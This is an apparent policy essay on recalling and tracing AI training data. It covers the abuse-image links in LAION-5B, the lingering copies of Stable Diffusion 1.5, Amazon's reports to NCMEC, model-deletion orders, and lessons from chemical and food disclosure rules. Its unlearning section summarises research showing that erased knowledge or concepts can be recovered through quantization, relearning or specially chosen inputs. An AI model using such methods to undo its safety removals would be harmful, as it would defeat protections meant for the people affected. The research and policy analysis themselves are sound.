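LAION found the suspect links without opening them. In March 2023 it had computed a hash of every image so that users could tell if an attacker had replaced a picture after LAION collected it. It later compared those hashes with more than 16 million from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. It found 2,236 matches, including all 1,008 confirmed images.

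LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse images, and thinks most of the unconfirmed links no longer worked. But the bound covers only images that those organisations already knew about, and nearly all the matching used exact hashes, which miss resized copies. Stanford's report counted more suspected images than that, and called its own count a significant undercount.

The cleaned edition, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. OSHA's three-month deadline is for the warning, and LAION published its warning on the first day, so its timing does not compare badly. The bigger problem was that LAION had no list of the people who needed to see the warning. Users of the new edition must state their affiliation, which should make them easier to reach next time.

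### The models already trained on it

Stanford also wanted platforms to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator trained partly on LAION-5B, unless somebody had added safety measures. Thiel estimated that there were thousands of such models. Fortune (2023) reported that some victims appear in the dataset more than once, so memorisation is a particular risk.

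Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available on Hugging Face for months. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people downloaded it more than 6 million times in a single month in 2024. Runway, which had released the model, removed it that August, one day before the cleaned dataset came out. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, so its statement gave users no reason to delete their copies.

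Other copies stayed online. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it, and told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data the original was trained on. In aki0327's forum thread about the missing model, another user recommended a repository with the same content. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* was still online in August 2026, on a Hugging Face page labeled as a mirror of the withdrawn model.

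Retraining the model without the abuse images might not have made it safe. Stanford's report says the images probably influenced the model, but not necessarily by much, because it could already combine what it had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. A model trained only on legal images of both kinds might have the same ability. Recalling a contaminated dataset protects the people in the pictures, but someone still has to test what each model can do.

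### Face datasets that stayed in use

Earlier withdrawals had worked no better. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, and a researcher at Duke University took down DukeMTMC, a dataset of surveillance video of people on campus. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third one, and found that researchers had used the withdrawn datasets in hundreds of later papers.

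Many of those researchers used derived versions, which other groups had made by cleaning the photographs or adding labels, then published under new names. Taking down the original did not affect these versions. Models trained on MS-Celeb-1M were also still available, some under licences that allowed commercial use even though the dataset's terms did not. A recall therefore has to cover the datasets and models derived from the original, which requires someone to know what they are.

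### Amazon's million reports

Finding a hazard is of limited use if nobody records where it came from. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Amazon sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025 about suspected abuse images in data it had gathered for training. Amazon removed the images before training. But NCMEC called the reports "inactionable" because they contained almost nothing about where the images came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online, so it could not get them taken down or help the police look for victims.

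*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* records that NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports did not even include the image or its hash. US law requires companies to report CSAM when they find it but does not specify what a report must contain. Amazon said in its defence, in a statement to Engadget for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information because the data came from third parties.

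Amazon later had people review the images and found that 99.60% of its 1,098,047 reports about training data were false positives, while 4,376 concerned real abuse images. It had deliberately set its matching software to catch too much. Amazon retracted the false reports and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images, so it could trace at least those, despite what it had said in January. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

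The reporting form made matters worse because it had only one checkbox for "Generative AI". Amazon ticked it for real photographs found in training data, while other companies ticked it for pictures that a model had made. Pfefferkorn shows that, as a result, journalists and senators believed for six months that there was a flood of AI-generated abuse images, when at least 78% of the reports behind the story involved no such images.

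It is also unclear how much other developers found. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that these developers had made only "a handful of reports" about training data, but NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 besides Amazon's. "When in doubt, report" is good advice for a company with one faulty heater, but when software scans billions of files, each match needs human review and a source, or the useful reports will be hard to find among the rest.

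### Why a trained model cannot be separated into its ingredients

Amazon could delete the images because it had not yet trained on them. After training, it could not have removed them cleanly. Each training step slightly changes the model's parameters, and each change depends on all the earlier ones, so documents are not stored in separate places.

The difficulty appears even in a model with a single parameter. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example. The first example is 8, so it moves to 4. The second is 10, so it moves to 7. Subtracting the 4 that the first example added gives 3, but a model trained only on the second example would be at 5. The first example also affected the second step, because that step started from 4 instead of 0. Large models have billions of parameters and take many thousands of steps.

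The only sure way to remove an example from a model is to train the model again without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposed a version of this that needs less computation. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so that removing one item means retraining only one of the models. This helps with a few deletions but not with thousands of scattered ones. If a developer had divided LAION-5B at random into 1,000 parts, about 89% of the parts would have contained at least one of the 2,236 suspect links. Restarting an ordinary model from a copy saved during training would not help either, because in a shuffled dataset the first of those links would typically come up in the first 0.1% of training.

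Most research on unlearning therefore looks for ways to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. These methods can stop a model from producing a text in ordinary use, but the information often survives:

- Zhang, Wang and colleagues compressed "unlearned" language models by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine way to save memory, for *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Models that had kept about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge now showed 83% of it.
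- Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.
- Pham and colleagues found in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) that specially chosen inputs could bring back concepts that developers had tried to erase from image models.

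*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result. The researchers suppressed an ability in one model, then trained a partly randomised copy to imitate that model. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning the ability about as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. Because this method involves training another model, it is closer to making a new product than to repairing an old one.

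A regulator would also struggle to confirm that a developer had unlearned anything. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2021 that different datasets can lead to the same parameters, so the regulator could not prove from the finished model which data went into it and would need records of the training run.

### Orders to delete models

The nearest thing to a recall of an AI model is an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to delete models built on improperly obtained data. By December 2023 the agency had used this remedy in five cases, according to 404 Media.

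In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The company had 90 days to delete every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with the face data. In 2022 the owner of a weight-loss app for children had to delete algorithms built on data it had collected without parents' consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, agreed in December 2023 to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The duty to tell third parties comes closest to a product recall, because it extends to other companies.

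These orders avoid the problem of unlearning by requiring companies to destroy the whole model. They also take away what the companies gained, which a fine may not. But those companies had collected the data themselves and could work out which models had used it, whereas nobody has a list of the models trained on LAION-5B. A rule that covered any model trained even partly on improper data would also cover almost every large model if it were applied to data from the web.

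Courts and companies have so far been more cautious in copyright cases. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy the pirated book files but not its models.

Deletion makes sense when the data itself wrongs somebody and the model is cheap to replace, or when tests show that the model is dangerous. For lesser hazards, a developer could offer a repair, such as a filter on the model's output, as makers of faulty goods often do. A filter works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, since anyone who has downloaded the model can remove the filter.

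### What traceability would need

Toy makers can recall one batch because the batch number is on the toy. A dataset would need four kinds of record to allow the same kind of recall.

| Record | Contents | Use in a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Name, version number, release date, and whether the version is current, replaced or withdrawn | Shows which edition a developer used |
| Hashes | An exact hash of every item, plus a perceptual hash of every image | Finds known bad items without anyone opening them |
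| Recipients | A contact for each organisation that downloaded the data | Gives the warning somewhere to go |
| Descendants | Datasets derived from this one, models trained on any of them, and models built on those models | Shows what else is affected |

The first two require little storage. A common type of exact hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for all of FineWeb's roughly 24 billion documents would fit in less than 800 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of the text. The developer should keep the hash, the source address and the collection date even after deleting an item. With those records, Amazon could have sent NCMEC useful reports from the start.

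The last record needs a shared register, because no single company can see the whole chain. Each developer would enter the exact dataset versions it had trained on, and anyone who modified a model would link to the original. Hugging Face already has optional fields for both. With such a register, Civitai could have looked up what Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on. When researchers found a hazard, the register's operator could notify everyone downstream, and each would reply that it had deleted the data, retrained, added a safeguard or found that it was not affected. Commercial developers could keep their entries confidential, as chemical suppliers do with secret ingredients.

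People who share models anonymously would often ignore such a register. Platforms could still catch exact copies of a withdrawn model by comparing file hashes at upload. Fine-tuning, or changing even one parameter, would defeat that check, so platforms would have to recognise most of the thousands of derived models by comparing their parameters with the original's or by testing their outputs.

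## Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Like a safety data sheet, a register of datasets would help only if people acted on its warnings. OSHA counts on employers and workers to behave differently once they know about a hazard. Researchers have tested whether disclosure changes behavior in the cases of chemicals, pollution, drinking water and food, with mixed results.

### Who acts on a safety data sheet

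GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1992), a survey of construction, manufacturing and personal service businesses, provides the best evidence that employers use the data sheets. Of the 1,120 employers who replied, almost 30% had replaced a hazardous chemical with a less hazardous one because of information on a sheet. Over 56% reported a great or very great improvement in the availability of hazard information and in managers' awareness. OSHA considers substitution one of the most important uses of the information, and it protects even workers who never read a sheet.

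The survey relied on employers' own accounts and did not measure injuries or illness. It also found that 52% of employers were not complying with the Hazard Communication Standard, and many small ones had barely heard of it.

Workers get less from the sheets. In a 1991 study for OSHA, researchers gave 91 workers four sheets each and tested them on the contents. On average, they understood about two-thirds of the health and safety information. They did best on simple instructions, such as first aid, and had more trouble with effects on particular organs and with telling immediate effects from long-term ones. Eighteen of them also took a test on a shorter card written in standard phrases, and their average score was 6% to 23% higher than the averages for the four sheets. Education does not seem to solve the problem, since printing employees with 15 years of schooling scored 66.2% on a similar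 test.

An accurate warning can fail if the employer does not act on it. At a paper mill in Pennington, Alabama, sodium hydrosulfide drained into a sewer that contained sulfuric acid, and the resulting gas killed two contractors. The supplier's sheet had warned of this reaction and advised keeping large spills out of sewers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the contractors had too little training to understand the danger.

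### Pollution reports and water quality

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of the toxic chemicals that American factories release. The 1986 law that created it requires companies to report their releases but does not limit them. Reported releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999, and many policymakers credited the inventory.

Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* concludes from a study of petroleum refineries that people have overestimated the inventory's effect and underestimated the benefits of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Where reporting did lead refineries to clean up, it was probably because state and local governments used the figures. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of plants after the government added chemicals to the list, and found that large firms cut their total emissions but did not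 significantly cut the most harmful ones. In preliminary results from 2008, Bennear found no reduction in releases after the government lowered the reporting thresholds for lead and mercury, though she noted that most of the benefit may have come when reporting began.

The evidence for water is stronger. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send their customers an annual report on contaminants and violations of drinking water standards. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It estimated that larger utilities, which had to mail the report directly to customers, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) compared matched water systems across the country and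 also found that the requirement reduced violations.

Most households can't switch to another water company, so the utilities were probably responding to complaints, embarrassment or pressure from officials. Disclosure can therefore work without a competitive market, as long as the company has a specific failing to correct.

### Trans fat, cancer warnings and sesame

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries and found that labelling cut the artificial trans fat in products by 64.3% and the sodium by 8.9%, while consumers' energy intake fell by 6.6%. The trans-fat figure comes from only three studies, and its plausible range is 37.5% to 91.1%.

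American companies had to start listing trans fat in January 2006, and *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children* describes substantial changes to recipes afterwards. The label gave companies a clear target, because they could replace the fat with other oils and list zero trans fat. The new recipes also benefited shoppers who never read the label.

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, has a similar effect on some manufacturers. The state keeps a list of about 900 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm, and businesses must warn people of significant exposure to them. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) describes interviews with 32 business leaders. Of these, 78% said the law had prompted businesses to change their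 products. Among manufacturers, 81% used the list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63% said the law also changed what they sold outside California. Companies consistently said they would rather remove a chemical than print a warning about it.

The evidence from blood and urine tests is less certain. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) used a national health survey to track 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016. Levels generally fell whether or not California had listed the chemical. The typical level of PFOS, an industrial chemical that persists in the body, fell by 77% before California listed it in 2017. For chemicals listed during the survey, levels did not fall significantly faster among Californians than among other Americans. The law may have had little effect, or companies may have changed their products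 nationwide, in which case comparing Californians with other Americans would not show the benefit.

Knox and colleagues also found signs that companies replaced listed chemicals with similar unlisted ones. The typical level of bisphenol A, used in plastics, fell by 15% after its listing, while the level of bisphenol S, a close relative, rose by 20%. An AI developer could make a similar switch by replacing pirated novels with synthetic text from a model trained on them. The developer's source list would no longer include the novels, but the new text would still depend on them.

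A labeling rule meant to protect people with sesame allergies made some products worse for them. Sesame already had to appear in most ingredient lists, according to the FDA, but from January 2023 American food companies also had to declare it as a major allergen. Center for Science in the Public Interest's *FDA urged to prohibit food companies from intentionally adding an allergen* reports that many manufacturers cleaned up their production to prevent accidental contamination. Others deliberately added sesame and declared it so they wouldn't have to keep it out.

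The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that one of these companies supplied bread to schools and health centres across the Midwest. Although the practice was legal, the FDA said the agency "does not support" it because it leaves fewer safe foods for people with the allergy. Michigan Public (2023) spoke to a mother who now checks labels and websites two or three times, because nobody can see or smell the small amounts in the bread.

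AI developers can also declare a hazard instead of removing it. In California, Google published a short statement, covering products from Search to YouTube, which says that datasets may include copyrighted material and that some include personal information. The statement would be true whether Google removed nearly all the personal details it found or none of them. If developers had to report how many phone numbers were left after cleaning, they would have more reason to remove them.

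### Who would read a data sheet for a corpus

A sheet is more likely to change something if its reader has a decision to make. A data sheet for a training corpus would have at least five kinds of reader.

| Reader | Possible decision | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Company building on a model | Choose another model, add a filter or run extra tests | Hazards, languages and groups represented, sources of synthetic text |
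| Rights holder | Offer a licence, opt out or sue | Whether the developer used a particular work |
| Person described in the data | Ask for removal or complain to a privacy regulator | Whether the corpus contains that person's details |
| Researcher | Audit a source, or discard a test whose answers the model has seen | Dataset names and versions, and samples |
| Regulator | Investigate, order a correction or restrict the model | The full source list and supporting records |

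A company building on a model can use training data disclosures to compare suppliers and take precautions, but it still has to test the model. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data doesn't guarantee an unbiased model, and that it isn't required for one either, because a developer can give extra weight to underrepresented groups during training.

Rights holders and people described in the data need answers about their own work or information, but a right to ask is weak if few people use it. European consumers can ask whether a product contains certain very hazardous substances. In *Do consumers care about substances of very high concern in articles?*, 31.2% of survey participants thought this right had not improved protection because hardly anyone used it. For training data, a writers' association could help by asking about thousands of its members' books at once.

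### The three gaps

Shen and colleagues argue that current rules on training data fail in three ways. One is a *specification gap*, when a law requires information that doesn't serve its stated purpose. A California legislative committee said that people could not make informed purchases without knowing what data an AI product was trained on. After industry objected, legislators reduced the required "description" of the data to a "high-level summary" and let developers give its size as a range. The resulting law, AB 2013, requires developers to state whether their data includes copyrighted material, but an author needs to know whether it includes her book.

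The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the law requires companies to do and what anyone makes them do. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce its requirements. Shen and colleagues recommend assigning enforcement to an agency with enough resources and setting penalties in proportion to the violation. They add that enforcing disclosure can take staff away from work on more serious abuses.

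Even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem called the *impact gap*. For disclosure to work, readers have to understand the information and have an alternative to choose, and their choices have to push developers towards better practices. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, but these have not stopped predatory lending. If every good model has trained on much the same web pages, someone who objects to those pages has no good alternative.

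Defenders of disclosure have a good answer to part of this objection. The Knight Institute argues that transparency laws can break technology companies' monopoly on information about their systems and help people make decisions as citizens as well as consumers. Journalists, auditors and officials can read a complicated document for everyone else. Shen and colleagues agree and recommend designing disclosure rules for these intermediaries.

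The Toxics Release Inventory shows how disclosure can work. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp note in *Information Disclosure Policy* that the raw data takes considerable expertise to interpret, so some state governments published their own analyses. Bazilchuk (2006) reports in *TRI* that firefighters used the inventory to find possible contamination after Hurricane Katrina, and that investment companies consult it before buying shares.

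Intermediaries have already changed what AI organisations do. For example, LAION withdrew LAION-5B because of researchers' findings. But those researchers had a specific list of links to examine, so intermediaries can narrow the impact gap only if the law first closes the specification gap.

Open Future expects lists of websites to also be useful in another way, even if they don't help individual authors. If the lists are as similar as it suspects, lawmakers might spend less effort on disputes over individual works and more on sharing AI's profits with the people who produce public information. This could happen even if no consumers switched products.

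The evidence from other products supports Shen and colleagues on specification and enforcement, but suggests that they put too much weight on consumer pressure. Food companies removed trans fat and water utilities reduced violations before most customers had studied the figures. They had an incentive to act because they were reporting something they could improve. A developer that reports "contains copyrighted works", as nearly all its competitors must, has no such incentive.

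### Why naming a source is riskier than giving a warning

A chemical supplier can reduce its legal risk by warning customers. If a worker sues over a burn, the supplier can argue that its safety data sheet described the danger and recommended gloves. The warning also gives the employer a chance to prevent such injuries.

A chemical safety warning lets a worker put on gloves before handling the product. When an AI developer discloses that its training data includes a collection of pirated novels, it has already copied them, so the disclosure gives the novelists evidence but doesn't prevent the harm. The same is true for people whose medical records are in the training data.

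Copyright damages can give developers in the United States a strong incentive to stay vague. For a registered work, a copyright owner can usually claim at least $750, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. As a rough example, a developer that used 10,000 registered books without permission would owe at least $7.5 million if a court ruled against it. If naming the collection raised the chance of that outcome by one percentage point, disclosure would add $75,000 to the developer's expected damages, which is 30 times the maximum penalty for one violation under AB 2013. European fines are large enough to reverse that incentive, but only if the regulator imposes them for vague answers.

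Most hazard warnings do not create the same conflict. A developer that tells a hospital to test for planted text, or explains that its model was trained on few records of elderly patients, is in much the same position as the chemical supplier, because the warning may help its defence if something goes wrong. Lawmakers could therefore require hazard statements without first settling every dispute over copyright.

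A safe harbour, which gives a company legal protection if it meets certain conditions, could make naming sources less risky. American copyright law already does this for websites that host users' uploads, shielding them from damages if they meet conditions such as removing infringing material when notified. The Environmental Protection Agency similarly reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them.

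The simplest legal protection for training data disclosures would bar people from using them as evidence against the developer. Developers would probably disclose more, but authors would lose much of the benefit. The protection would also defeat the main purpose of the European summary, which is to help people enforce their rights.

A narrower protection would be fairer. A developer that filed a complete list on time could still owe authors compensation but avoid the much larger damages for wilful infringement. A developer that corrected an honest mistake within, say, 30 days of discovering it could avoid a fine. Neither protection should cover a company that knowingly leaves out a source. The European Parliament has also proposed presuming that a developer used protected works if it fails to disclose its data, which would give developers another reason to disclose.

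### Bans, limits, approval and liability

Product law often goes beyond disclosure. A ban makes sense when people can identify the hazard and no amount of it is acceptable. In training data, the clearest case is child abuse images, for which a warning on a data sheet could never be enough. A ban on planted text would do little, since the developer usually doesn't know it is there.

Limits on content work for measurable hazards. Denmark restricted artificial trans fat in food in 2004. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* cites an estimate that the restriction prevented 26.5 deaths from coronary heart disease per 100,000 people a year between 2004 and 2006. A limit can also protect people who eat in restaurants and never see a label. The United States also went beyond labelling in 2015, when the FDA decided that the oils containing most artificial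 trans fat were no longer generally recognised as safe.

A regulator could set a similar limit on how many times a corpus repeats the same private phone number, because a program can count the copies. Bias and dangerous knowledge depend more on what the finished model does, so a regulator could not yet set a sensible limit for them.

When a product needs approval before sale, the company must first satisfy a regulator, as pesticide makers do. The company has to produce the evidence, but the process is slow and the regulator needs agreed tests. Approving every new version of a general chatbot on the basis of its corpus would be hard to justify while experts disagree about what makes a corpus safe. Approval is more practical for a medical product with a defined use, because the regulator can test it on the patients it is meant for.

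Strict liability makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful, which gives it a reason to look for hazards that no regulator has listed. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a company to produce evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The directive covers harms such as injury and damaged property, so it would not help a novelist whose book was copied. It could help a patient injured by a chatbot's advice. The patient would need to show that the product was defective, but would not need to identify which document in the training data caused the answer.

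Another option is to regulate how companies manage their hazards. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied just over 31,000 plants and found that these rules had a measurable positive effect on environmental performance. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to search its corpus for leaked records, set a target for removing them and measure what remained. The regulator would not need to choose one limit for every corpus, but it would have to read the plans, because a developer could otherwise set a target it had already met.
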